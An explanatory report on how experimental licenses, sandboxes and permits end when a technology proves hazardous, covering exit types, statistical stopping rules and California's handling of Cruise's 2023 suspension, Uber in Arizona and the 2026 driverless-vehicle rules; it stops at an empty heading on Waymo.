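# How experimental licenses end when a technology proves hazardous during the trial

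## What is an experimental license, and in what ways can it end?

On October 24, 2023, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) ordered the robotaxi company Cruise to stop commercial service with its driverless cars, after one of them dragged a pedestrian in a collision in San Francisco. California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) set no date for the cars' return and required Cruise to show first that it had corrected the faults that led to the order.

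Cruise held an experimental license, meaning a permit, exemption or authorization that lets a technology operate in the real world before it meets the ordinary legal standard. Medicines in an epidemic and untried financial products have reached the public in the same way. These licenses take very different legal forms, which lawyers usually study separately, but in each case an authority gives permission before it knows how dangerous the technology is. It therefore needs a plan in case the technology proves hazardous. The central part of that plan is the exit condition, a rule stating when and how the license ends or changes, and who decides.

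Governments take the risk because some evidence comes only from real use. A test track can't reproduce the full variety of streets, weather and human behavior, and a trial of a few thousand patients will probably miss a side effect that strikes one in fifty thousand. A ban that lasts until the maker proves the product safe may never end, because the ban prevents the maker from proving it. California instead requires manufacturers to test autonomous vehicles in stages, first under controlled conditions, then on public roads with a safety driver, then without one, before they can apply to offer a commercial service. *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026) gives the required distance as 50,000 miles in each road phase for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones.

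The legal scholar Sofia Ranchordás argued in *Innovation Experimentalism in the Age of the Sharing Economy* (2015) that a regulator who cannot predict what an innovation will do can try temporary rules on a small scale and review them, instead of regulating without enough information or waiting for more. Regulators rarely run such experiments only to gather evidence. In *Experimental Regulations and Regulatory Sandboxes* (2021), Ranchordás traced the first sandboxes to a British policy of making the United Kingdom the world capital of financial technology. Temporary rules are also easier to pass, because opponents know that the old rule will come back if the experiment fails.

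### The legal forms

A testing permit lets a developer run an unproven product in public to collect evidence. Under rules the California DMV adopted in April 2026, the permit lasts two years. The manufacturer must show that it could pay $5 million in damages, and it may not charge the public for rides. Paid service requires a separate deployment permit. That permit is a borderline case of an experimental license because it has no end date but still limits its holder to approved areas, hours and speeds, and imposes reporting duties that ordinary motorists don't have.

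A regulatory sandbox is a program in which a regulator lets selected firms test a product for a limited time under relaxed or adapted rules. According to the OECD's *Regulatory Sandbox Toolkit*, the purpose is to understand an innovation's opportunities and risks and then develop suitable rules for it. Ranchordás reports terms of six to twelve months in Britain and up to two years in France. The regulator normally sets the conditions for entry and expulsion in advance. Some sandboxes, however, waive no rules. The French data protection authority's sandbox only helps firms comply with privacy law, which still binds them in full, so participants hold no experimental license.

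In a no-action letter, the regulator (often its staff) promises not to enforce a rule against an activity that the applicant has described. The letter gives limited protection because the rule stays in force. It generally does not bind courts or private litigants, and once the regulator withdraws it, the regulator can enforce the rule against the holder again.

An emergency use authorization (EUA) is US permission to use an unapproved medical product, or an approved one in a new way, during a declared emergency. The Food and Drug Administration grants it on less evidence than ordinary approval requires. It has no fixed expiry date and lasts until the emergency declaration ends, unless the agency revokes it sooner.

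Experimental laws work on a larger scale. A legislature, or a regulator it has authorized, changes a rule for one region or group and adds a sunset clause, which ends the change on a set date unless someone renews it. Ranchordás gives the example of letting drivers exceed the speed limit by 20 km/h at weekends on certain highways, then comparing traffic flow and air quality there with roads that keep the old limit. By 2018, more than 50 Dutch statutes allowed regulators to adopt experimental rules. Everyone within the scope of such a law benefits from it, so there may be no individual license for an authority to suspend. The lawmaker has to change the rule or wait for it to expire.

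### The exits

Any of these permissions can change or end in several ways, and the table shows what usually applies to a license with an individual holder. The party with the burden of proof must convince the decision-maker and loses if the evidence is inconclusive.

| Exit | What happens | Who must act | Who bears the burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction | The license continues, but for fewer places, hours, vehicles or users | The authority | The authority to impose it, the holder to have it lifted |
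| Suspension | The activity halts until the holder corrects stated faults | The authority | The authority to impose it, the holder to have it lifted |
| Revocation | The authority withdraws the license, and the holder normally needs a new or restored one | The authority | The authority to revoke, the holder to return |
| Lapse | The term runs out and nobody renews it | Nobody | Nobody, unless the holder wants to continue |
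| Surrender | The holder gives the license up | The holder | Nobody |
| Extension | The experimental terms continue to a later date | The holder applies and the authority agrees | Usually the holder |
| Conversion | Ordinary, lasting permission replaces the experimental license | The holder applies and the authority agrees | The holder, normally to the full ordinary standard |

For an experimental law, the legislature or the delegated regulator fills the authority's role, and the law's supporters must make the case for extending it or making it permanent.

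A restriction leaves most of the experiment running. When California DMV judges that an incident does not call for a full stop, it can reduce a fleet's size, area or hours, or require a human in the car again. Suspension and revocation are not fully distinct. Under its deployment rules, California DMV lifts either one when it is satisfied that the manufacturer has addressed the deficiencies. It wrote in its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) that "there is no set time for a suspension," and a suspension that the department never lifts has the practical effect of a revocation.

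The authority needs grounds to restrict, suspend or revoke a license, but once it issues the order, the holder must earn reinstatement, the return of the license, and is the one harmed by delay. A manufacturer in California can ask for a hearing on an immediate suspension, but the request does not lift the suspension. It is less clear than it used to be which side has to persuade the other at that hearing. California DMV's *Express Terms*, a draft in which old and new wording run together, includes a clause, apparently from the previous rules, that required the manufacturer to "show cause" why a suspension should not continue. The adopted rules omit the clause and leave such matters to the state's general procedure for administrative hearings.

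### Default at expiry

Lapse differs from the other entries in the table because it requires no decision. The default at expiry is whether the activity stops or continues on the end date if nobody acts. An open-ended license has no expiry, so the activity continues by default. The choice of default can determine the outcome of a trial.

In an invented example, human drivers cause two serious crashes per million miles, and a driverless fleet covers one million miles in its first year. Whichever side carries the burden of proof must show a result that would occur less than 5% of the time if the fleet were exactly as dangerous as human drivers. If crashes are independent and occur at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. At the human rate, the fleet's expected number of serious crashes is two.

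- To prove the fleet more dangerous than human drivers, the authority needs six crashes. At the human rate, six or more would happen in about 1.7% of such years, while five or more would happen in 5.3%, just over the limit.
- To prove the fleet safer, the holder would need a result that even a perfect year cannot supply. At the human rate, a year with no crashes has a probability of e⁻², or 13.5%. Only after about 1.5 million miles without a crash would the probability fall to 5%.

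Any result from zero to five crashes is therefore inconclusive, so whether the same fleet keeps driving depends on its permit. Under a one-year permit that lapses, the holder must prove safety to continue, so the fleet stops even if it had no crashes. Under an open-ended permit, the authority must prove danger to stop the fleet, so it keeps driving even after five crashes.

In practice, the two kinds of permit differ less sharply. California has both, and its two-year testing permit ends unless the manufacturer applies for renewal at least 60 days ahead and the department approves. But the grounds that the California DMV lists for refusing renewal are a violation of the rules or a finding that the cars pose an unreasonable risk. The department therefore needs a reason to refuse, which is less demanding for the manufacturer than having to prove safety again. California DMV's *Final Statement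 of Reasons* (2026) also explains that the two-year term of a driverless testing permit restarts whenever the department approves a change to the test's operating limits. A company that keeps expanding its tests may therefore never reach a renewal date, although the department reviews each expansion.

The applicant for a deployment permit carries a heavy burden at the start, and must have done enough testing to satisfy the department that the system poses no unreasonable risk of accident, death or injury. After that the permit is valid until the department suspends or revokes it or the manufacturer surrenders it. The department can stop the service on safety grounds with 30 days' notice if it has "good cause" to find an unreasonable risk, or at once if it determines that there is an imminent hazard. Good cause is a much lower standard than the 5% test in the invented case. Several other grounds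 require no proof of danger, including misrepresenting safety information and failing to answer the department's questions, and one of the two grounds against Cruise was of this type. Such grounds matter most under an open-ended permit, because the holder could otherwise benefit from keeping the authority uninformed.

In California, the remaining difference between testing and commercial service is that testing stops if neither side acts, while commercial service continues. Even this difference is less clear under other laws. Under the US Administrative Procedure Act, for example, a federal license for a continuing activity does not expire while the agency considers a renewal application that the holder filed on time, so a delay by the agency benefits the holder.

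### The theory of experimental legislation

Defaults matter because trials often end without a clear answer. The main claim in the scholarship on experimental legislation is that a legal experiment needs a stated question, an end date and an evaluation. Ranchordás defines an experimental legal regime as a temporary instrument, limited in place or subject, for testing a new policy or legal solution. The law that creates it should set out its objective, its duration and the criteria for judging it. No result can count as a failure if the question was never stated, and a decision-maker who reaches the end date without an evaluation has no evidence on which to base a decision.

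Experiments also raise a legal problem because they treat people unequally. The French financial regulator has complained that a firm in a sandbox escapes rules that still bind its competitors. Courts have accepted such differences under certain conditions. In 1993 the French Constitutional Council required that an experiment's nature and scope be defined precisely, and that an evaluation lead to keeping the measure, modifying it, applying it generally or abandoning it. Ranchordás goes further, arguing that the expected knowledge justifies the unequal treatment, so an experiment too badly designed to produce knowledge is legally disproportionate.

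Many experiments fail by that standard. In 2012 the Netherlands let dentists set their own prices under an "experimental" law that covered the whole country at once, which left no comparison group. The government ended the experiment early under political pressure and disregarded the regulator's preliminary evaluation, which was too limited to show whether the measure was working. In 2019 the French Council of State reviewed two decades of experiments and found contradictory objectives, badly drawn samples, and measures that authorities had extended to everyone before the evaluation was done.

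Ranchordás proposes remedies drawn from field experiments in social science. They include comparison groups that run at the same time as the trial, random assignment where the law allows it, and guidelines on who will evaluate the trial and which circumstances justify ending or extending it, which are in effect exit conditions. Ranchordás does not expect lawmakers to meet the standards of a clinical trial, and concedes that random assignment will be difficult in practice.

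The theory fits experimental licenses imperfectly because it was built for testing rules, and a license also tests a product. A sandbox can show that a waived rule was unnecessary for protecting consumers, or that the product cannot be made to comply with the ordinary rules, and the license should end differently in each case. Under the theory, ending a trial early is also a common flaw of legal experiments, because a shortened trial teaches less. But when people are getting hurt, the license may need to allow an early stop, since waiting for the planned evaluation gives the authority a better answer but exposes more people to the hazard.

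## How much evidence of harm justifies stopping a trial?

An authority that can stop a trial early can err by halting a safe technology (a false alarm) or by letting a hazardous one continue (a miss). Requiring stronger evidence before acting leads to fewer false alarms but more misses, and only more data can reduce both.

A miss attracts more attention than a false alarm because newspapers can name its victims, while nobody knows who would have been protected by a technology that was wrongly stopped. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND report, Kalra and Paddock thought that failing to recognize a safe driverless car might worry people less, but they still counted it as a serious error because it leaves everyone exposed to human drivers for longer.

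Stopping is unusual for AI products in general. *The Law of Stop* (2026) reports that something interrupted the deployment in only about 20% of roughly 1,200 incidents from a public database of harms involving AI. Not all of the other 80% were failures to act, since one harmful output may not justify withdrawing a product.

### A threshold for stopping

Let p be the probability, given the evidence so far, that the technology is hazardous. Let B be the benefit lost by stopping a safe technology and H the harm avoided by stopping a hazardous one, both in the same unit, such as injuries. An authority that stops the trial loses B if the technology was safe, so its average loss is (1 − p)B. If it continues, its average loss is pH. Stopping is the better choice when

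pH > (1 − p)B, or equivalently p > B/(B + H).

The threshold is 50% if H equals B, 10% if H is nine times B, and 1% if H is 99 times B. An authority can therefore be right to stop a technology that is probably safe. At a threshold of 10%, nine out of ten technologies that only just reach it will turn out to be harmless.

The rule comes from medicine, where Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, applied it to a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. (In the medical version, B is the gain from treating a sick patient, so the letters are swapped.) Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, point out that doctors often don't follow the rule. They attribute this partly to the original model leaving out the decision-maker's own values. An authority might give double weight to injuries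 among bystanders, who never agreed to the trial. If all the harm falls on bystanders, that lowers a 10% threshold to about 5%.

Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting an outcome twice, once in the probability and again in the stakes. A regulator would do this if it called a technology hazardous just because someone got hurt. The regulator should define the hazard beforehand, for example as a crash rate three times the human rate, and then estimate how much harm that crash rate would cause during the rest of the trial.

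### Why a suspension needs less evidence than a revocation

So far the authority has had only two choices, to continue or to stop for good. Suppose it can also suspend the license for a tenth of the remaining term and investigate. In this invented case the investigation always finds the truth and costs 9% of B, and H is again nine times B. The average losses, in units of B, are:

- continue: 9p
- suspend and investigate: 0.1(1 − p) + 0.09
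- revoke: 1 − p

Continuing the trial has the lowest expected loss when p is below about 2%, and revoking the license has the lowest when p is above 90%. Between those values, the authority should suspend the license. Suspension and revocation protect the public equally well if the technology proves hazardous, but a mistaken suspension loses only a tenth of the benefit, while a mistaken revocation loses all of it. Pauker and Kassirer found the same pattern in medicine, where a doctor should order a test when the probability of disease lies between two thresholds.

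The 2% figure assumes that the authority can investigate only during a halt. If it could learn just as much while the service kept running, it should investigate first and suspend only once p passed 10%, which is still far below the threshold for revocation. The gap between the suspension and revocation thresholds narrows if investigations are unreliable. It also narrows if the holder is a small firm that would not survive the pause, because suspension would then be revocation in practice.

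Irreversible choices need more caution than this arithmetic allows for. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974, as summarized in *Metis AI* (2026), that when a decision is irreversible and its consequences are uncertain, there is value in keeping the ability to act differently later. Revocation can be irreversible if the firm dismisses its engineers, and expansion can be irreversible too. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a technology that a firm can scale up but never scale back, and about which the firm may know more than the regulator. The regulator gets the best guaranteed outcome by capping the scale at each date according to what it has learned so far. Experimental licenses differ from this model because an authority can shrink a fleet again, although it can't reverse the injuries. Refusing an expansion should need even less evidence than a suspension,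 because existing users keep their service.

### What a clean record proves

Many trials begin with no serious accidents. The rule of three gives the highest rate of harm still reasonably compatible with such a record, which the license holder will naturally present as proof of safety. If each use causes harm with probability r, the probability of n uses without harm is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for r gives a rate of about 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

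In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who reported complication rates of zero. After 300 operations without a death, a surgeon can rule out only a death rate above 1%. That 1% is an upper bound, and the true rate may be far lower. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug-safety staff who use the bound to assign a frequency to a side effect can make it look more common than it is.

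Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to road deaths. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no worse, a fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. One death would raise the distance to about 435 million miles. Showing that the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet.

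Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode when Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove self-driving cars safe by test-driving them before release. They recommended pilot studies under rules that change as evidence arrives.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

The fleets have since grown far beyond what RAND assumed. By June 2026, Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It reports 841 fewer crashes involving any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, it reports a 95% reduction, which implies about 3 crashes instead of the 58 that human drivers would have had.

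Waymo counts its own crashes using federally required reports, regardless of fault. It compares them with the crashes of everyone who drives a passenger vehicle on surface streets in the same areas, including drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo weights the human crash rate toward the districts where its cars drive most. The weighting matters because the human rate of injury crashes is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. Waymo also raises the human rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that people never report to the police. Without that increase, Waymo's injury crash rate would still be about 74% lower than the human rate.

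This is strong evidence that the service has been safer than the driving it replaces. Stopping the trial over a false alarm can therefore cause injuries as well as inconvenience, because at these rates, replacing a million Waymo miles with human driving adds about three injury crashes. The comparison doesn't show that the cars are safer than a sober, attentive driver, and it doesn't adjust for time of day.

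The analysis also can't show whether Waymo's death rate is lower than that of human drivers. Waymo says it has too few miles to test fatal crashes separately. Even zero deaths over 271 million miles would give an upper bound of 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, about the same as the human rate that RAND used. The analysis doesn't cover freeways either, so it has no bearing on the incidents that led California to bar Waymo from them in November 2026.

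The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by auto insurers, independently compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), it found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police, over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The estimate is based on 64 crashes, and the researchers had to judge which incidents an ordinary driver would have reported. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate.

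IIHS could not calculate a rate for any other company, because federal rules require firms to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo publishes its driverless miles. Without mileage, crash counts can mislead. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) reports that monthly incidents with autonomous vehicles rose very slightly between late 2020 and 2024, while incidents per mile driven in California fell, although neither trend was statistically significant. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage. This method can show that a fleet has an unusual share of one kind of crash, but not whether it crashes too often. An authority that wants to apply any of the tests in this section should therefore make mileage reports a condition of the license.

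### Looking more than once

Regulators check the data as it comes in rather than testing once after 271 million miles, and each check is another chance for a run of bad luck to look like a hazard. If a test has a 5% false-alarm rate when performed once, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 14% with five evenly spaced checks of the accumulating data, and to about 19% with ten.

Clinical trials have the same problem, so researchers decide in advance when to analyze the results and how strong the evidence must be to stop. In a group-sequential design, they analyze the results after each batch of patients and require stronger evidence each time than they would from a single test. Stuart Pocock proposed in 1977 using the same strict threshold at every analysis. With five analyses, the threshold is a result that chance would produce only about 1.6% of the time. Peter O'Brien and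 Thomas Fleming proposed in 1979 a threshold that is almost impossible to meet at the first analysis and relaxes to about 4% at the last. Both methods keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%.

In many large trials, a data monitoring committee of doctors and statisticians independent of the sponsor reviews the results as they accumulate. Its members can see which patients received the treatment, while the investigators usually can't. The committee recommends whether to continue, change or stop the trial. It treats the statistical line as a guide and also considers how serious the harms are and whether they make biological sense. Many committees accept weaker evidence to stop for harm than to stop for benefit, which is consistent with the threshold rule when H is large.

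The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can also order a clinical hold, which delays a planned drug trial or suspends one under way, in whole or in part. During a full hold, the sponsor may not give the drug to new patients and must take existing patients off it unless the FDA allows them to continue for their own safety. Grounds for a hold include an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury, and a failure by the sponsor to supply enough information to assess the risk. The FDA can therefore stop a trial in which nobody has been harmed. The sponsor must correct the deficiencies before resuming the trial, and the FDA has 30 days to answer once the sponsor has responded to all of them.

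### A sequential test for harmful events

A commercial service has no batches of patients to review, and the authority that issued its permit may want to reconsider after every accident. The sequential probability ratio test, which the mathematician Abraham Wald published in 1945, allows this. Suppose a product causes one harmful event per million uses if it is safe and three if it is hazardous. Also suppose the authority accepts a 5% chance of stopping a safe product and a 20% chance of clearing a hazardous one.

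The test tracks the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the hazardous rate explains the data than the safe rate does. Each event multiplies the ratio by 3. Each million uses multiplies it by e⁻², or 0.135, because use without harm is evidence of safety. After k events in T million uses, the ratio is 3ᵏ × e⁻²ᵀ. The authority stops the product when the ratio reaches 0.80/0.05 = 16, and clears it when the ratio falls to 0.20/0.95 = 0.21. The error rates are approximate because events come in whole numbers.

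After one million uses, four events give a score of 81 × 0.135 = 11, which is below the stopping line, while a fifth would raise the score to 33 and cross it. The same four events would have crossed the line if they had all come within the first 810,000 uses.

| Events so far | Stop if the latest came within | Clear if no more occur by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.78 million uses |
| 1 | – | 1.33 million |
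| 2 | – | 1.88 million |
| 3 | 0.26 million uses | 2.43 million |
| 4 | 0.81 million | 2.98 million |
| 5 | 1.36 million | 3.53 million |

An authority that planned to check only once, after a million uses, could stop the trial at four events, since a safe product would cause that many only 1.9% of the time. But that single check would miss nearly two-thirds of hazardous products. Wald's test requires a fifth event at that point because the authority has been checking all along, and it misses fewer hazards because the authority can keep checking. The test can also take a long time, because the score hardly drifts if the true rate is two per million, so the license still needs an end date.

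The score also connects the count to the decision threshold through Bayes' rule. If the authority initially gave the product a 1% chance of being hazardous, four events raise p to just under 10% and five raise it to 25%. With H at nine times B, the authority should stop at the fifth event, as in Wald's test. If it had started at 5%, three events would have been enough. The two methods agree in the 1% case because of the numbers chosen, and an authority that adopts the customary 5% and 20% error rates without considering B, H and its initial doubts may be using the wrong stopping line.

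### What counting cannot settle

The test gives every event the same weight, but a single accident can justify stopping a trial if it reveals how the technology fails, as California's regulators judged after the Cruise crash. If investigators find a fault that is a thousand times likelier in a hazardous product than in a safe one, p rises from 1% to 91%. The test also assumes that failures are independent, but every car in a fleet may run the same software and so share the same fault. An investigation can also weaken the case for stopping, if it shows that another driver caused the crash or that the fault is easy to repair.

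Unreported harm is harder to deal with because it is missing from the count. In the example above, if users report only one harmful event in three, a hazardous product produces one report per million uses, which is the rate the test treats as safe. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking of any study that found no harm how thoroughly the researchers looked, in how many people and for how long. The same questions apply to the low complaint rates in Utah's sandbox for legal services, since a client may not know that the advice was bad. Serious car crashes are hard to overlook, which is one reason the statistics work better for driverless cars than for most other products.

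The product may also change during the trial. Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases because separating them would leave too few crashes for a reliable comparison. Suppose a new release drove five million miles and had serious crashes at the same rate as human drivers, nearly twenty times the fleet's rate to date. It would be expected to have about one serious crash, and the fleet's overall reduction in serious crashes relative to human drivers would fall from 95% to 93%. An authority could restart the count with each major release, but by the rule of three, the new version would have to drive about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show that it was no worse than human drivers. The company might replace it before then.

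## What happened when California suspended Cruise and later restricted Waymo?

In October 2023, California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits after a single crash. In November 2026, it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after a series of incidents in which nobody was injured, but let the rest of the service continue. The department did not decide either case by comparing crash rates. Between the two cases, it rewrote its rules to allow orders milder than suspension, so the cases also provide some evidence of what those powers add.

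### The order against Cruise

At about 9:30 p.m. on October 2, 2023, an unidentified driver hit a pedestrian in a crosswalk near Market Street in San Francisco, and the pedestrian fell into the path of a driverless Cruise car. According to the suspension order (California DMV, 2023), the Cruise car braked hard to a complete stop, then tried to pull over with the pedestrian underneath. It traveled about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour before stopping again with the pedestrian still under it.

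The next day, officials from the department and the California Highway Patrol met with Cruise to discuss the accident. By the department's account, the video that Cruise showed them ended when the car first stopped, and nobody from Cruise mentioned that it had moved again. The department learned of the second movement from another government agency. It asked for the rest of the footage, received it on October 13, and suspended the permits on October 24.

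The department gave two grounds in its order, the car's behavior and Cruise's silence about it. On the first, it wrote that pulling over "may have caused" further injury, and that Cruise's cars "may lack the ability" to respond safely when an incident involves a pedestrian. The crash had happened under Cruise's deployment permit, but the department had the same concern about the cars that Cruise was testing without drivers. It stopped those cars until it could determine whether they were safe, without claiming to know how often they would fail. This is consistent with the threshold argument for how to act when the evidence is incomplete.

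The California DMV wrote that Cruise's omission hindered its ability to evaluate the cars' safety in time. This objection would stand even if the cars were safer than human drivers, because a regulator that depends on the permit holder for evidence can't tell a safe fleet from a dangerous one once it stops trusting that evidence. The department didn't have to prove that Cruise lied to suspend the testing permit, because the testing rules cover "any act or omission" that makes the testing an unreasonable risk. For the deployment permit, it used a rule that involves a more serious accusation, that the manufacturer had "misrepresented" safety information.

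The order took effect at once, with no end date. Cruise had 60 days to ask for a hearing, but asking would not pause the order, and the police could impound any car that Cruise operated under the suspended testing permit. The department told Cruise what it had to do before it could get the permits back. Cruise kept a third permit, for testing with a safety driver, so it could still gather evidence on California's roads.

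### Cruise's defense

Cruise said it had shown the department the whole video on October 3. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, partly supported this in a report that Cruise published in January 2024. The firm found that employees had played the full video, or tried to, in their meetings with regulators that day, but that a poor internet connection had probably kept some officials from seeing all of it. The employees knew about the dragging but did not mention it, because they expected officials to notice it in the video. Quinn Emanuel found no intent to deceive. It blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude toward regulators, and said managers were preoccupied with correcting press reports that blamed Cruise's car for the first impact.

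Cruise paid for that report, although much of it is unflattering to the company. Even if the report is entirely correct, it rebuts only the charge of lying. The officials still left the meeting without knowing the most important fact about the crash, which people at Cruise knew.

Cruise had a better argument about the car's behavior. A human driver caused the first collision, and the sequence that followed was rare. Cruise's fleet had covered several million miles without a driver, and one such event is weak evidence of how often they happen. But the event showed how the system could fail. The software mistook the collision for a side impact and responded as usual by clearing the lane. Any car with the same software might have done the same with a person underneath. In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay put after a crash of this kind.

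Cruise changed its software within weeks of the suspension, but the department did not reinstate its permits. A company that can correct a maneuver with an update has no comparable way to prove that it will fully report the next failure.

### Penalties and GM's exit

Three other authorities penalized Cruise for leaving out information. In June 2024 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) approved a settlement under which Cruise paid $112,500. The commission was involved because it sets the requirements for charging passengers for driverless rides (CPUC, 2026). In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, because its crash reports had not mentioned the dragging. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation.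 It paid $500,000 under a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors drop the charge if the company keeps to agreed terms.

Together these penalties came to about $2.1 million. General Motors (GM), the majority owner, had put more than $10 billion into Cruise since 2016, so fines this small could hardly have changed its plans. The suspension hurt Cruise far more. Two days after the order, Cruise stopped its driverless cars in every other city too. Its chief executive resigned in November 2023, and in December it dismissed about a quarter of its staff. In 2024 it resumed driving in Phoenix, Dallas and Houston, and then in two towns south of San Francisco, always with a person behind the wheel.

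On December 10, 2024, GM announced that it would stop funding robotaxis, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to build up the business. Cruise never got its California permits back. A background paper from the California State Assembly, written after November 2025, lists Cruise as the only company that has lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a driver.

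Cruise's trial never legally ended. California had suspended the permits without revoking them, it still allowed testing with safety drivers, and Cruise could have kept applying for reinstatement. The service closed for good because GM stopped funding it, but the suspension had made that decision much more likely. It left Cruise with a large payroll and no driverless service for more than 13 months, while Waymo continued to expand. GM might have left anyway, since other carmakers had given up on robotaxis without losing a permit (Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in 2022). The record supports only that the order stopped the cars and made it more expensive to bring them back, and that GM then declined to pay. An authority that suspends a license without setting an end date should expect this outcome fairly often, even when it intends the halt to be temporary.

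### Uber in Arizona

Uber's trial in Arizona ended in much the same way, although the state had almost no rules to apply. On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car with a safety driver killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe. Eight days later Governor Doug Ducey wrote to Uber's chief executive that he had directed the state's transportation department to suspend Uber's testing. Uber had already paused its tests across the country. In May it closed the Arizona program and laid off about 300 people.

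Arizona had attracted Uber partly by requiring no special permit to test with a safety driver. The governor could therefore act faster than California later did against Cruise, but his letter included no procedure for Uber to return and no list of faults to correct. In 2019, the National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the safety driver's inattention had probably caused the crash, and that Uber's weak safety practices and Arizona's insufficient oversight had contributed. Uber also held a California testing permit at the time but chose not to renew it. The permit lapsed on March 31, 2018, so California did not have to act.

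### California's rules before and after April 2026

California's exit conditions were far more detailed than Arizona's. In 2023, however, the deployment rule listed grounds for suspending or revoking a permit but mentioned no milder measures, so the department had to persuade companies to accept anything less. In August 2023, after a Cruise car collided with a fire truck, the department asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and the company agreed.

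Rules adopted on April 28, 2026, allow California DMV to order such limits, as the department announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The table compares the adopted text, California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, with *Suspension or Revocation of Permit*, the provision of the California Code of Regulations in force when the department suspended Cruise.

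| Deployment permits | October 2023 | Since April 28, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Milder orders | None in the rule | Limits on fleet size, area, road type, weather or hours, or a human in the car |
| Immediate action over safety | Suspension, if the vehicles "are not safe for the public's operation" | Restriction, suspension or revocation, if deployment poses an "imminent hazard" |
| Action over safety on 30 days' notice | No general ground | "Good cause" to find an unreasonable risk |
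| Misleading information | In the permit application (30 days' notice), or about safety (immediate) | In any submission (30 days' notice), or about safety (immediate) |
| Open federal recall of the driving system | Immediate suspension of the recalled vehicles | Still a ground for immediate action |
| Return | The department verifies that the manufacturer has corrected the fault | The department must lift the order once satisfied that the manufacturer has addressed the fault |

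Under Section 228.16, deployment permits are open-ended. No renewal date forces a review, so the department can change the terms of a running service only by issuing an order or ruling on a request from the company. For example, the company needs approval to add a new type of road, and must first test for at least 25,000 miles and update its safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe.

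A manufacturer that wants one of the new restrictions in section 228.22 lifted submits data describing how it has addressed the fault. The section sets no minimum mileage, so a company that has lost access to freeways could regain it with less driving than it needed to get it originally. That is sensible if the fault is narrow and the company understands it, but risky if the fault shows that the original testing missed something.

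Section 228.24 governs the timing and grounds of all three orders. Under the old rule, the only general safety ground led to immediate suspension, so the slower route with 30 days' notice is new for safety cases. The new term "imminent hazard" appears to require more of the department than a finding that the vehicles "are not safe". The definition of unreasonable risk now also includes "exacerbating injury", which fits the Cruise crash, where another car had struck the pedestrian first.

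The section lets the department restrict, suspend or revoke a permit, but the grounds are the same for all three. To impose any of them immediately because of the cars' performance alone, the department must find an imminent hazard. Under the threshold argument, milder orders could be based on weaker evidence. California's rules don't explicitly provide for this, but the department could do it in practice because it decides what counts as a hazard.

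The recall ground is much simpler to prove. If NHTSA has an open recall on a fleet's driving system, the department can suspend the recalled cars without any finding of its own. A manufacturer that reports a defect to NHTSA must send California a copy the same day, which alerts the department to a reason to stop the manufacturer's cars. If the department always used this ground, companies would have a motive to delay reporting, so it has good reason to suspend on this ground only when the company cannot keep the cars safe until the repair is ready.

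Under section 228.26, the hearing process also depends on how quickly the order takes effect. If the department gives 30 days' notice, the manufacturer has ten days to request a hearing before the order takes effect, and the department must postpone the order if it has not ruled by the effective date. After an immediate order, the manufacturer has five days to request a hearing, which the department must hold within 21 days of the request. The cars stay off the road in the meantime, so an unjustified immediate order could stop a company's service for several weeks before anyone reviews it. The director of the department that issued the order, or an employee the director appoints, hears the case.

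Several of the new provisions would have made Cruise's omission harder. The department can demand videos, software version numbers and a description of every similar incident, and it can shorten the deadline if it suspects an imminent hazard. Failing to respond is now itself a ground for suspension. But the sensor data that each car must store for three years only has to cover the 30 seconds before a collision, and in the Cruise crash the important footage was from after the collision. The department can ask for later footage, but the storage requirement does not guarantee that it will exist.

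### Waymo and the freeway construction zones

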